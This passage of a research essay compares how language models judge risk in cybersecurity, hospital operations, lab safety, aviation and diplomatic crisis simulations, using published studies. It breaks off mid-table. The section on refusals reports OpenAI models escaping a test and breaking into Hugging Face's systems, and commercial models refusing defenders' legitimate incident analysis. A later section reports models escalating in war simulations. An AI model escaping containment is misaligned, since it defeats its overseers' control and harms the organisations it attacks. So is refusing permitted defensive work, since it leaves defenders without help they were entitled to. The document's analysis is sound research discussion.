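The tests used 25 attacks from four public datasets, plus five false alarms. An incident counted as over once the plan had contained the attack, established its extent, preserved the evidence, removed the attacker, strengthened the system and restored the service. The score was the average number of actions this took, and an action counted twice if it included unnecessary steps, so lower scores were better.

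| System | Actions to recover | Failed recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Small model with all three methods | 13.46 | 3.0% |
| Without retrieval | 14.68 | 4.1% |
| Without planning | 20.87 | 7.8% |
| Without fine-tuning | 25.68 | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.21 | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, full size | 17.09 | 4.5% |
| OpenAI o3 | 17.28 | 4.2% |

The small model beat three much larger models that were among the strongest available in 2025. Fine-tuning made the largest difference, but the fine-tuned model with retrieval and no planning still did worse than all three.

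Fine-tuning probably taught the small model to apply general knowledge in the form that the task required, rather than lessons from incident records that the large models had missed. Hammar and colleagues ran attacks on their own test network and wrote 500 training examples by hand, then had Gemini 2.5 and o3 generate the rest, over 99% of the total. The small model therefore learned mainly from text written by two of the models it later beat, and that text could hardly contain private experience that those models lacked.

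The scoring also depends on published ideas of good practice, because the researchers compared the models' plans with reference plans based on standard procedures. The reference plans end by restoring the service, so a plan that never restored anything would fail. In SOCpilot, however, every proposal to restore a machine broke the rules. A model that proposed restoring a machine could therefore look competent in one study and reckless in the other. Neither study measured what an unnecessary shutdown would have cost a business.

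The published results group incidents by dataset and do not report the five false alarms separately, so readers cannot tell whether the models overreacted to them.

### A planning method that stops to ask

The same researchers later tried to make the small model recognise when it should not go ahead. In *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) again had it propose three actions and predict how much longer the recovery would take after each. If the predictions differ too much, the system chooses none of the actions and asks for feedback, which could come from a human expert or from a test on a virtual copy of the network. It measures agreement as

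consistency = exp(−0.9 × *v*)

where *v* is the variance of the three predictions, meaning their average squared distance from the mean. Identical predictions give a consistency of 1. Predictions of 5, 5 and 6 further actions have a variance of about 0.22, which gives a consistency of 0.82. The system goes ahead only above 0.9, so in this case it would stop and ask.

The researchers chose this threshold so that at most 5% of hallucinated actions, here meaning actions that bring recovery no closer, should get through. They set it using 100 sets of proposals in which the preferred action was known to be hallucinated. The 5% limit is guaranteed only if new incidents resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

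The system needed 12.02 actions on average, compared with 16.21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the large models. The chance of a hallucinated action was 2%, rising to 6% when the researchers removed the option to stop. The system requested feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of these requests were unnecessary.

The comparison with the large models is not quite fair, because the system received written explanations of why its proposed actions would or would not work, and the large models apparently did not. Still, the result is encouraging. Published accounts of incidents may rarely show engineers stopping to consult a colleague, but the researchers built that pause into the system around the model, so they did not need thousands of such stories.

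This method catches uncertainty well, but a skewed prior can make a model consistently wrong. If all three predictions rest on the assumption that a night-time transfer must be theft, they may agree closely, and the system will then go ahead without requesting feedback from someone who knows the backup schedule and would correct the mistake.

### Retrieving internal documents

Almost everyone Thurner and colleagues interviewed mentioned retrieval as a way to give a model the missing context. Only one, a manager, reported using it, in a system that trains new employees. The manager said new staff now learned the job much faster but gave no measurements. Another participant successfully did something similar by hand. When he had a log from an unfamiliar Cisco device, he gave a model the device's documentation, then the log, and asked it to explain what had happened.

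The two experiments that reported figures did not test internal playbooks. The retrieval system in the 2025 study by Hammar and colleagues used outside threat information and reduced the average number of actions from 14.68 to 13.46, a modest gain only slightly larger than the variation between repeated runs. Retrieval should help mainly by supplying recent facts. The paper gives the example of a software flaw discovered after a model's training ended. The model can suggest a specific repair if it has retrieval, but otherwise it can only suggest isolating the affected machine.

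SOCpilot comes closer because its policy text resembles a page from an internal rulebook. The prompt always contained the right page, whereas a real retrieval system would have to find it. The mixed results suggest that a model given the document may not use it as its owner intended. But SOCpilot's policy text has only four short rules, and a full playbook would also explain whom to call and what to do when a manager says no.

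Playbooks may be less useful than they sound. Hammar and colleagues describe a common complaint that playbooks consist of generic steps that non-experts find hard to carry out. Barbieri and colleagues cite research showing that analysts often depart from the written steps in systematic ways. A model that follows the playbook exactly might therefore behave differently from the people who wrote it.

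Closed cases would be a better guide to what analysts do. One manager suggested comparing each new alert with similar past alerts, which might show, for example, that the last 300 night-time transfers were all backups. None of the participants had built such a system. Case files can also be poor and may omit the reasons behind a decision, just as those reasons can go unrecorded when lawyers keep investigators from writing breach reports.

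Confidentiality is another obstacle. All but one of the participants distrusted the companies that provide language models, because a centre's files contain customers' data and details of their defences. Almost all thought running a model on their own machines would solve this, yet 19 of the 25 also used commercial cloud services in their centres. One manager had caught employees forwarding work data to their private email to paste it into ChatGPT. In medicine, some researchers have trained models on private hospital records rather than relying only on retrieval, but nothing comparable appears in these security studies.

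### When a model refuses to help

A model that has the necessary knowledge can also fail a defender by refusing to help. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its security team used AI agents to investigate more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, according to SC Media. The team first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the team's requests, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The analysis required large amounts of real attack code, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

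Hugging Face's team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which kept the attacker's data and any stolen passwords inside the company. Hugging Face estimates that its approach took hours instead of the usual days.

GLM-5.2's success shows that an available model could do the task. It does not show how well the commercial models would have done it, but nothing in the company's account suggests that they lacked the knowledge. More security writing in their pretraining data would not have removed a safeguard that blocks attack code. It might help a model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, since in the biology study by Lee and colleagues, models that kept more hazardous knowledge tended to refuse fewer harmless questions. But that helps only if the model decides whether to refuse, and some providers also use separate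 filters.

Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, argues that such refusals put defenders at a disadvantage because attackers can choose a model with few restrictions. It recommends that centres measure how often their models refuse and keep an alternative ready. The advice is sensible, but the article offers no refusal rates of its own, and Cisco sells security products. Hugging Face drew a similar lesson and advised defenders to test a model they can run themselves before an incident. Few centres have Hugging Face's experience running models, and a model without safeguards could also help an employee attack the company.

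Refusals can also distort research on judgement. If a test counts refusals as wrong answers, a model that refuses often will seem to lack knowledge, and a developer might buy more training data when the real problem is a filter. In SOCpilot, all 800 requests produced a plan, so refusals do not explain why the models and the analysts chose different actions.

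## What hospital records add to a model trained on public text

Hospital records, like the case files of a security operations centre, cover routine cases as well as serious ones. Privacy rules keep nearly all hospital records off the web, but a hospital can train a model on the records it holds.

*Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Lang1, a family of language models trained on records from NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York. Lang1 predicted outcomes such as a patient's return to hospital better than models trained on public text did. However, most of its skill came from fine-tuning on known outcomes, and much less came from training on the text of the records.

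### Earlier models trained on clinical notes

Hospital notes contain grammatical errors and unexplained abbreviations, unlike the fluent, edited journal articles that a web crawler finds. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) tested whether this difference matters by comparing 12 models on three tasks, such as finding the sentences in a discharge summary that call for follow-up. A model with 770 million parameters, trained only on notes, matched or slightly beat a general model about four times its size. On the follow-up task, the smaller model scored 80.0 and the general model 78.0, on a scale that penalises both missed sentences and false alarms.

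These tasks test whether a model understands a note, which is a different skill from predicting what will happen to the patient. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, attempted such predictions with NYUTron, a small model they trained on 4.1 billion words of NYU Langone's notes. NYUTron needed a separate version for each kind of prediction. Its successor is Lang1.

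### Lang1 and its test suite

Lang1's private text consists of 80 billion tokens from 180 million notes about 11.7 million patients. The researchers combined it with 627 billion tokens from the internet and sampled equally from the two sources. The one-billion-parameter version trained on about 315 billion tokens, the equivalent of two passes through the records but only a quarter of the web text. Training it took about 30 days and would have cost roughly $180,000 at cloud prices.

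The test suite, ReMedE, draws on 668,331 notes. For each test, a model receives one note and answers a multiple-choice question on one of five topics: whether the patient will return within 30 days of discharge, whether the patient will die in hospital, how long the stay will last, whether the insurer will deny the claim, and how the patient scores on the Charlson Comorbidity Index, a standard measure of long-term illness. Jiang and colleagues call these operational tasks because the answers help a hospital plan its beds, staff and spending. The test notes are from 2024, later than any of the pretraining records.

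The researchers score each model by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%.

### Scores before and after fine-tuning

Jiang and colleagues first tested the models zero-shot, without any training examples of the task. On four of the five tasks, both general and medical models scored between 36.6% and 71.7%. A score below 50% means that a model ranked patients incorrectly more often than correctly. On the fifth task, predicting death in hospital, the best score was 94.2%.

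A revision of the paper, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), expands the zero-shot comparison to 14 models. DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, did best, with an average of 72.5%. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 59.5%, but on a cruder test. The researchers could not see the probabilities behind its answers, so for most tasks they asked each question ten times and counted the replies. Both models are now old, and neither version of the paper tests a model close to the strongest of late 2026.

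Fine-tuning changed the scores greatly. The table compares the one-billion-parameter versions of Lang1 and Meta's Llama 3.2. Llama's pretraining data consisted of 9 trillion tokens of other text, with none of NYU Langone's private records. Each fine-tuned score comes from a model fine-tuned only on that task.

| Prediction | Lang1, zero-shot | Llama, zero-shot | Lang1, fine-tuned | Llama, fine-tuned |
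|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return within 30 days | 48% | 56% | 77% | 72% |
| Death in hospital | 56% | 62% | 96% | 95% |
| Length of stay | 55% | 49% | 77% | 73% |
| Long-term illness score | 54% | 52% | 90% | 88% |
| Insurance denial | 43% | 38% | 87% | 85% |
| Average | 51% | 51% | 85% | 83% |

Before fine-tuning, the hospital records gave Lang1 no advantage on average. Fine-tuning raised both models' scores by more than 30 points, after which Lang1 scored a little under three points higher than the other model.

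Jiang and colleagues report a larger headline margin, saying that the fine-tuned Lang1 beat fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size by 3.64 to 6.75 points. They apply that range to both the small Llama and a 70-billion-parameter model, but their own chart shows the small Llama only one to five points behind. To fit the 70-billion-parameter model into memory, they fine-tuned only a small set of added parameters, whereas they adjusted every parameter in Lang1. The 70-billion-parameter model averaged 80.5%, below the fully fine-tuned small Llama, so the lighter fine-tuning probably explains part of why it trailed Lang1.

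The 2026 revision gives the small Llama an average of 72.4%, against 85.2% for Lang1. These figures do not seem comparable, because the Llama figure matches a model fine-tuned on all five tasks together, while the Lang1 figure matches models fine-tuned on one task each. Jiang and colleagues say that joint training lowered Llama's average by 10.4 points and Lang1's by 0.4. On that basis, Lang1's lead was about 2.4 points with separate training and 12.4 with joint training. The records may therefore help most when one model has to learn several tasks.

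### What the records contributed

Jiang and colleagues also tested Lang1 repeatedly during pretraining. Its reading comprehension improved as it trained on more text, but its predictions about patients stayed close to chance. Further training on general instructions did not improve these predictions, so unfamiliarity with the question format does not fully explain the poor results.

Lang1 failed at these tasks even though it was pretrained on billions of words of the relevant private text. A lack of specialised knowledge therefore cannot fully explain why pretraining was insufficient. Jiang (2025) had conjectured this explanation in an August talk about the project, on the grounds that the internet lacks the knowledge these tasks need. A more likely reason is that a discharge note is written before anyone knows whether the patient will come back. In pretraining, a model learns to predict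 the next word of the note, which seldom requires it to connect the note with what happened weeks later. Fine-tuning teaches that connection directly by pairing each note with its outcome.

Pretraining on the hospital's notes made fine-tuning more efficient. The researchers compared Lang1 with a version of the small Llama further trained on published biomedical text. They fine-tuned both to predict readmission, using between 100 and 362,259 notes with known outcomes. Lang1 predicted readmission better at every sample size, and its largest lead, 17.9 points, came with 100 notes. Published medical writing was a poor substitute for the hospital's own notes, at least for this task.

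With all the labelled notes, the pretrained Lang1 scored 4.71 points higher than an identical model without pretraining (7.03 points in the first version of the paper). The difference measures the combined benefit of pretraining on records and web text. Isolating the value of the records would require a Lang1 trained only on the web text, but the researchers list only versions trained on records alone and on the mixture. The comparisons with Llama give some evidence of the records' value, although the models also differ in other ways.

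If the same holds for security work, training a model on thousands of playbooks and case files might do little to help it tell which alerts are serious. It would also need alerts labelled with what they turned out to be. Few teams have hundreds of thousands of these, so the result with 100 notes is more relevant. Private text may be most useful to an organisation that has plenty of ordinary writing but few serious incidents to learn from.

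### Moving to another hospital

A model that has learned one hospital's habits may be less useful elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues tested this with records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Lang1 scored 51.6% on predicting readmission there before fine-tuning and 66.4% after fine-tuning on New York patients. Fine-tuning on Boston patients instead raised the score only slightly more, to 67.7%. The small Llama reached 60.8% after fine-tuning on the New York data.

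Much of what Lang1 learned in New York therefore carried over, though its 66.4% in Boston is well below the 77% it scored in New York. The Boston test set differs in several ways, so local practice doesn't explain the whole drop. NYUTron had a similar problem within a single hospital group. According to NYU Langone's *Creating Foundational AI Models for the Health System*, its performance fell between a Manhattan hospital and a Brooklyn hospital with different patients, and local fine-tuning made up the loss.

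Skills also carried over between tasks, but unevenly. Fine-tuning Lang1 on readmission alone raised its score for predicting deaths from 56% to 84%. Fine-tuning on the other tasks helped little with predicting insurance denials, where the score stayed between 57% and 61%, compared with 87% after fine-tuning on denials. A denial depends on the insurer's rules and the hospital's paperwork as well as the patient's health. Fine-tuning on denials lowered the score for predicting deaths to 30%.

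### Ranking patients and estimating risk

AUROC measures only whether a model ranks patients in the right order of risk, so it is a limited test for skewed priors. Fewer than 2% of the patients in the test died in hospital. A model that predicted a fifth of them would die could still score 94%, provided it gave the highest risks to the patients who did die. The low zero-shot scores therefore show that the models ranked patients poorly, but they don't show whether the models predicted too many deaths or too few.

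That question concerns calibration. A model is well calibrated if about 30% of the patients to whom it gives a 30% risk have the outcome. Jiang and colleagues found the fine-tuned Lang1 models well calibrated on all five tasks. This makes sense, since fine-tuning showed them the outcomes of ordinary patients in roughly their true proportions, including the nine in ten who did not return within a month. These patients had not been selected for dramatic cases, the way published ones are. The 2025 paper's calibration charts do not cover the general models, so the study cannot show whether public text had skewed their priors.

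Training on hospital records does not guarantee good calibration. Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026) discusses models that learn from millions of patient histories and then generate possible futures. If 60 of 100 simulated futures include a return to hospital, the predicted risk is 60%. The commentary warns that this figure only counts plausible simulations and might not match the real rate, so hospitals should check it against actual patient outcomes. It also recommends checking whether a model relies on administrative shortcuts, such as discharge codes, instead of the patient's condition.

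### Why diagnosis may be different

Models trained largely on public text do very well at diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Revell (2026) explains in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that the system imitates a panel of clinical experts who propose diagnoses and debate them before settling on an answer.

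On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, according to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. Physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and internet search, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. According to the same report, the technology site TechCrunch objected that the physicians were generalists, while specialists or teams normally handle cases this difficult. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess.

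Diagnosis is one of the most thoroughly published skills in medicine. A case report describes the symptoms and test results and then names the disease, so a model that learns to predict the text also learns to connect those findings to the disease. Some medical publishers block AI crawlers, but textbooks and other websites repeat much of the same knowledge. Hardly anyone publishes accounts of which patients an insurer refused to pay for, or of patients who went home as planned.

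Published cases overrepresent rare diseases, which could lead a model trained on them to suspect rare diseases too often. MAI-DxO's score of 80% on the emergency cases is some evidence against a severe bias. It is weaker evidence about patients with nothing seriously wrong, because the emergency cases came from hospital admissions, and doctors send many patients with milder illnesses home.

*Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) fits the same pattern, with general models tending to beat medically specialised ones, particularly at answering questions. When the answer is in the published medical literature, a strong general model may have little to gain from specialised training.

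The contrast between diagnosis and operations is plausible, but nobody has tested it properly. MAI-DxO could request more information, whereas the models in the Lang1 study had to answer from a single note. MAI-DxO is also newer than the general models in that study, and the two studies use different measures. A fair test would give the same current model both kinds of task.

Two of the five operational tasks also complicate the explanation. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models predicted deaths well without fine-tuning because published case reports describe the warning signs. But the fine-tuned models also did best on deaths, so that task may simply be easier. The zero-shot models did badly on the Charlson index even though its scoring rules are public. This may be partly due to the test, which took the correct scores from diagnosis codes that the models were not given. The question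 printed in the 2025 paper also offers both "score 3 to 4" and "score 4 to 7" as answers, so a score of 4 fits both.

Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, are developing a health model that draws on Mayo's clinical data, according to Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation*. If they publish results with and without those data, they could show how much hospital records add to a model much stronger than Lang1.

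### Patient records and safety procedures

Patient records are only a stand-in for the writing organisations keep about risk. The notes in Lang1's training data describe patients' illnesses and treatment; they don't set out emergency procedures or analyse staff mistakes. Hospitals tend to put such material in separate documents, such as confidential patient-safety reports.

A low score on these tasks is also different from poor professional judgement. NYU Langone reports that NYUTron predicted readmission better than six physicians did. Physicians read and write such notes every day, but that experience evidently does not teach them all the patterns that a model can learn from hundreds of thousands of outcomes. A general model that does badly at the task may lack statistics that no individual doctor knows either.

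Hospital outcomes are unusually easy to label, because a patient either returns within 30 days or does not. A security team could similarly label its closed alerts as real attacks or false alarms. Cases in which an engineer should have stopped and called a colleague would be harder to label, because the file records only what the engineer did. Experienced people would have to decide what the better choice was.

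## Laboratory and aviation safety, where much of the writing is public

Much of what laboratories and airlines write about safety is public, so if models also judge risk badly in these fields, withheld writing is unlikely to be the main cause. In laboratory tests, models do fairly well on the rules but often misread the scene they are given, which more text might not fix. The aviation studies are harder to interpret because most test whether a model can sort or imitate reports, not whether it can judge risk.

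### Rules and hazards in the laboratory

Government regulations, textbooks and suppliers' safety sheets explain how to handle chemicals. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) draws on public texts for a test with 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 laboratory scenarios. The scenarios come with 3,128 open-ended tasks, in which a model must list an experiment's hazards or predict the consequences of a particular mistake.

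OpenAI's GPT-4o answered more than 86% of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with a human baseline of 65.5%. No model scored above 70% at identifying hazards in the scenarios. Giving models safety documents through retrieval often lowered their scores, which suggests that their main problem was not a lack of rules. These models date from late 2024, so current models may score differently.

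In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat newer models on images from a laboratory robot with cameras on its head, torso and wrists. The 164 tasks were set at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood. The models answered multiple-choice questions about safety. In an open-ended part, they had to name what was unsafe, explain the danger and plan what to do, which could mean stopping, warning a person or refusing the task.

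| | Multiple choice | Open-ended safety score | Severe hazards underrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with relevant training | 92.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 52.6% | 22.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2% | 51.2% | 26.5% |
| OpenAI o3 | 78.5% | 48.5% | 45.7% |

The open-ended score averages several measures, so it is not strictly comparable with the multiple-choice score. Still, people scored only five points lower on the open-ended questions, while GPT-5.2 scored 23 points lower. The last column shows how often a model underrated the danger of scenes in the two most dangerous of the four categories. The percentages are consistent with about 70 such scenes, of which GPT-5.2 underrated 23.

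GPT-5.2 named 70% of the unsafe factors that the human annotators had marked, but only 42% of the factors it named were on their list. For people, the figures were 85% and 90%. Because GPT-5.2 listed too many hazards and also underrated a third of the severe ones, it seems to have trouble ranking them. The main results do not include how often models rated a harmless scene as dangerous, so they cannot show whether the models overestimate or underestimate danger overall.

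Part of the problem is visual. Sun and colleagues found that the models paid little attention to transparent glassware and that sharper images helped them recognise hazard symbols. They also found that GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet became substantially less safe when the explicit safety rules were removed from the prompt. Both models had presumably encountered such rules in training, but they applied them more reliably when the prompt included them.

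### Judging a real experiment

*LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the best source for results on models from 2026. Experienced chemists and materials scientists turned original laboratory records into 756 open-ended questions, most of which include a photograph, chart or instrument reading. Claude Opus 4.7 came first of eight models with 45.8% of the available marks, followed by GPT-5.5 with 43.6%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

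These scores are better than they look, because people with PhD-level training also scored low. On a subset of 100 questions, five such people averaged 45.9% and five undergraduates averaged 31.0%, while Opus 4.7 scored 43.7%. On the 21 questions specifically about safety, GPT-5.5 scored 46.9%, Opus 4.7 36.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 28.2%, but that is too few questions to establish which model is safest.

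Li and colleagues also had experts classify the mistakes of the three best models. In 40.0% of the errors, the model misread the evidence, and in another 35.8%, its conclusion or action did not fit the evidence. In one case, a chemist needed a representative sample of a mixture of solid and liquid. The model proposed filtering out the solid and analysing only the clear liquid, which would be reasonable for a different purpose. A further 7.3% of the errors came from applying a common laboratory rule when the details of the case required something else.

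One category, mistaking normal for abnormal, is close to what a skewed prior would produce. The main results do not give its exact share, but it and two other categories together make up the remaining 16.9%, so a tendency to see trouble in ordinary observations was at most a minor source of error. A skewed prior could also contribute to some of the other mistakes, for example by leading a model to the most familiar explanation.

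Laboratory safety regulations are public, but companies and universities keep many of their experimental records and accident reports private. If models score well on rules but poorly on particular cases, the cause could therefore be that these records were missing from their training, or that the models are bad at applying what they know.

A test by a chemistry company suggests that private records contain information models lack, though the test concerned chemical reactions, not risk. Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) found in *onepot-Bench 0* that the leading models generally did well on basic questions about molecules. The company then asked models to predict whether reactions from its own laboratory had worked. A simple statistical model trained on the company's internal data beat every language model on all eight types of reaction, except for Claude Opus 5 on one.

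Most of the models outside the Claude family were too optimistic about the reactions. Chemists publish successes more readily than failures, so the models may have learned skewed expectations from published text, but Wang and colleagues did not test that explanation. They also chose equal numbers of successes and failures, so if most reactions in ordinary laboratory work succeed, a model with accurate expectations would also look optimistic on this test.

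### Why aviation reports are public

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in 1976 to make incident data available to researchers, according to *Cause Identification from Aviation Safety Incident Reports* (2014). Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and maintenance staff report to it voluntarily and in confidence. NASA runs the system, and two of its analysts process each report before it is anonymised, as *Natural Language Processing of Aviation Occurrence Reports for Safety Management* (2023) describes.

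People who file these reports face little legal risk. Regulations bar the Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses pilots, from using the reports to punish anyone, except where they concern an accident or a crime. *Sequential Classification of Aviation Safety Occurrences with Natural Language Processing* (2025) explains that formal accident investigations likewise aim mainly to prevent a repetition, not to assign blame. US law also keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident out of lawsuits for damages. Lawyers who discourage written reports on cyber breaches fear that those reports will be used in such lawsuits.

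Many of the public reports describe people handling a problem well. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one about a crew who received a warning about the slats, the movable panels at the front of the wing, while preparing to land. They declared an emergency, asked for fire trucks to meet them, went through the checklists, briefed the flight attendants, told the passengers and landed. According to the report, the maintenance log already had two entries about the same fault. Few security teams publish anything comparable about an intrusion they contained.

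ASRS is still a poor measure of how often events happen. People choose what to report, and protection from punishment gives them a particular reason to report when they may have broken a rule. *The record is part of the task* (Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues, 2026) reports that NASA's analysts then merge reports of the same event and choose which ones to examine in detail. Training on the whole database would expose a model to many incidents that ended safely but hardly any uneventful flights.

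Even public reports may not reach a model. Visitors find ASRS reports through a search form, and a crawler that only follows links could miss most of them unless another site hosts a copy. Airlines also keep records from their internal reporting schemes private. Pilots' unions objected to the sale of Spirit Airlines' data partly to protect such records.

### Testing models on aviation reports

Investigators often classify the human causes of an accident with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System. *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2025) tested whether a model could do this from the National Transportation Safety Board's public accident reports. There were ten codes, for causes such as poor judgement, inadequate training or bad conditions, and each report could have several.

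Before further training, an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 chose exactly the right set of codes for 4% of the reports. Ahmadi and colleagues then trained it on 1,000 examples, some of them synthetic, and rewarded correct answers. Afterward, it chose exactly the right set for 18%, and its score for partly correct answers reached 88%. On key measures, it beat GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two inexpensive general models from 2025.

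Exact match is a strict standard, because a model that finds three of four causes gets no credit, and the test set had only about 100 reports. Still, the result shows that public reports and a public coding scheme were not enough to make a small model good at applying the scheme. Lang1 similarly needed examples with known outcomes before its training on hospital notes became useful. Neither task requires deciding what to do while a situation is still developing.

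*Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (2026) comes closer to testing judgement. Models had to classify traffic near an airport without a control tower as normal, a warning or a hazard. GPT-4o did best, getting 83% correct with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. The newer GPT-5.4 did about as well at its best, scoring 0.820 against GPT-4o's 0.828 on a measure that weights the three categories equally.

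Small changes to the prompt had large effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.792 on the same measure without examples and 0.675 with several. Because scores depend partly on the prompt, a low score is weak evidence that the training data lacked something. The measure also combines false alarms with missed hazards, so it cannot be used to tell which error a model tends towards.

Mascia and colleagues reversed the task and asked models to invent hazardous situations, which they compared with real ASRS reports. Examples in the prompt made the output about 52% more likely to follow the required format and use permitted values, while simple fine-tuning made it less likely. The researchers counted a combination of causes as plausible if it had occurred at least once, so a model could score well even if it presented rare accidents as common.

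Sorting reports correctly is also limited evidence that a program understands them. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) points out that a program can assign a report to the right category without identifying the safety concepts in it or how they relate.

It also matters when a record was written. Ihshaish and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict which part of a faulty cockpit display a workshop would replace. The customer's report might say only that the display goes blank in flight, while the technician's report comes after the diagnosis. On a scale from 0 to 1, classifiers that read the technician's report scored 0.46 higher. Accident reports have a similar advantage because their writers know how the flight ended. A model trained on them may learn to explain accidents better than it learns to recognise one in progress.

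None of these aviation results includes a score for experienced pilots or controllers on the same tasks. They show that access to the field's writing does not make every task easy for models, but they do not show that models judge aviation risk worse than competent people do.

### Written procedures and actual work

A more basic objection is that even complete access to an organisation's documents would not teach a model how the people there work. Safety researchers distinguish *work as imagined*, what managers and procedure writers expect people to do, from *work as done*, what people actually do. A playbook mostly records work as imagined. The security analysts who depart from their written steps are one example of the difference.

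Some of the best evidence comes from observers who sat in airline cockpits. In *On error management* (2000), the psychologist Robert Helmreich reported that more than half of the errors they recorded were deliberate departures from procedure. Only about 2% of these departures had consequences. They are still risky, because a skipped check would sometimes have found a problem. A model trained only on the manuals would expect such departures to be much rarer than they are.

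Some of what skilled people know may never be written down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this *tacit knowledge*, the things people can do or recognise without being able to explain them fully. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. No team succeeded using published articles alone. Every team that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one, and some teams with such contact still failed. Collins studied only a handful of laboratories, and he looked at a technical skill rather than decisions about danger, but his finding suggests that publishing more documents has diminishing returns.

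Near-miss reports are the best reply to this objection, because they describe how people actually do the work. Besides the checklists, which any manual would mention, the report about the wing slats includes the two earlier entries in the maintenance log. People more readily admit that they skipped a step or misunderstood an instruction when they are protected from punishment. A large collection of such reports could teach a model which procedures people find hard to follow, and why.

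People write near-miss reports when something surprises or worries them, so the adjustments they make on every flight rarely appear in them. An experienced pilot who sees trouble early and avoids it may have no incident to report. Interviews and direct observation can recover some of that knowledge.

### Patient-safety reports and a possible experiment

American hospitals also collect near-miss reports, but the law keeps them confidential to encourage candour. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send reports and analyses to a patient safety organisation, which makes them legally privileged. The privilege does not cover the patient's ordinary medical record.

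The law allows organisations to share anonymised reports, and a federal health agency publishes some anonymous cases with expert commentary, but hospitals have no public archive of individual reports on the scale of ASRS. Both systems address the same fear of punishment or lawsuits, aviation by removing names before publishing reports and medicine mostly by keeping them private.

That difference would make a natural comparison, and none of the studies described here attempts it. Simply comparing a model's scores in the two fields would not work, because the hospital questions might be harder. Researchers would need experienced people to answer the same questions, and could then calculate

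extra gap in the closed field = (experts' score − model's score in hospitals) − (experts' score − model's score in aviation)

A positive result would fit the idea that withheld reports matter but would not prove it, because medicine and aviation also differ in how much other text exists and in how well a written question can represent the work.

Because ASRS reports are public, researchers could run a more direct test by training two otherwise identical models, one with the reports and one without them or any copies. They could then ask each model how likely a given problem is to become serious and whether the crew should continue, divert or ask for help. Experienced pilots would judge the answers. Data on how often such problems actually become serious would have to come from flight data or cockpit observation, because ASRS cannot supply it.

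The main practical difficulty is that the reports contain little text. Ihshaish and colleagues used 89,194 of them, with a median length of 178 tokens, which suggests a total of very roughly 16 million tokens. Fan and colleagues restored a similar amount of medical text in their short training run and found no clear gain. Researchers would probably have to repeat the reports several times during training, or start with a model that has already learned a good deal about flying.

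## Crisis simulations and the published literature on escalation

Diplomacy also has contained incidents, crises that officials settle quietly, sometimes in talks that stay secret for decades. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put language models in charge of simulated countries in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), and the models tended to escalate. The researchers suggested that the scholarly literature might be partly responsible, which would make this tendency the result of a skewed prior. Nobody appears to have tested the idea directly, and later experiments support several rival explanations.

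### Eight simulated nations

Each simulation had eight nations, named after colours and loosely modelled on real countries. Some wanted to change the world order, while others wanted to preserve it. One model played all eight. On each of 14 simulated days, it wrote its private reasoning for each nation and then chose from 27 actions, which ranged from trade negotiations to a nuclear strike. GPT-3.5 summarised the consequences at the end of each day. The simulations started with an invasion, a cyberattack or a neutral situation, and each model played each scenario ten times.

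A nation's escalation score for a day was the sum of the points for its actions. The points double from level to level, apart from a fixed deduction:

points = 2ˣ − 4

where *x* is 1 for de-escalation, 2 for keeping the status quo, 3 for posturing, 4 for non-violent escalation, 5 for violence and 6 for nuclear escalation. De-escalation therefore earns −2 points and a nuclear action 60. These are the results from the neutral start:

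| Model | Violent actions | Nuclear actions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 9.78 |
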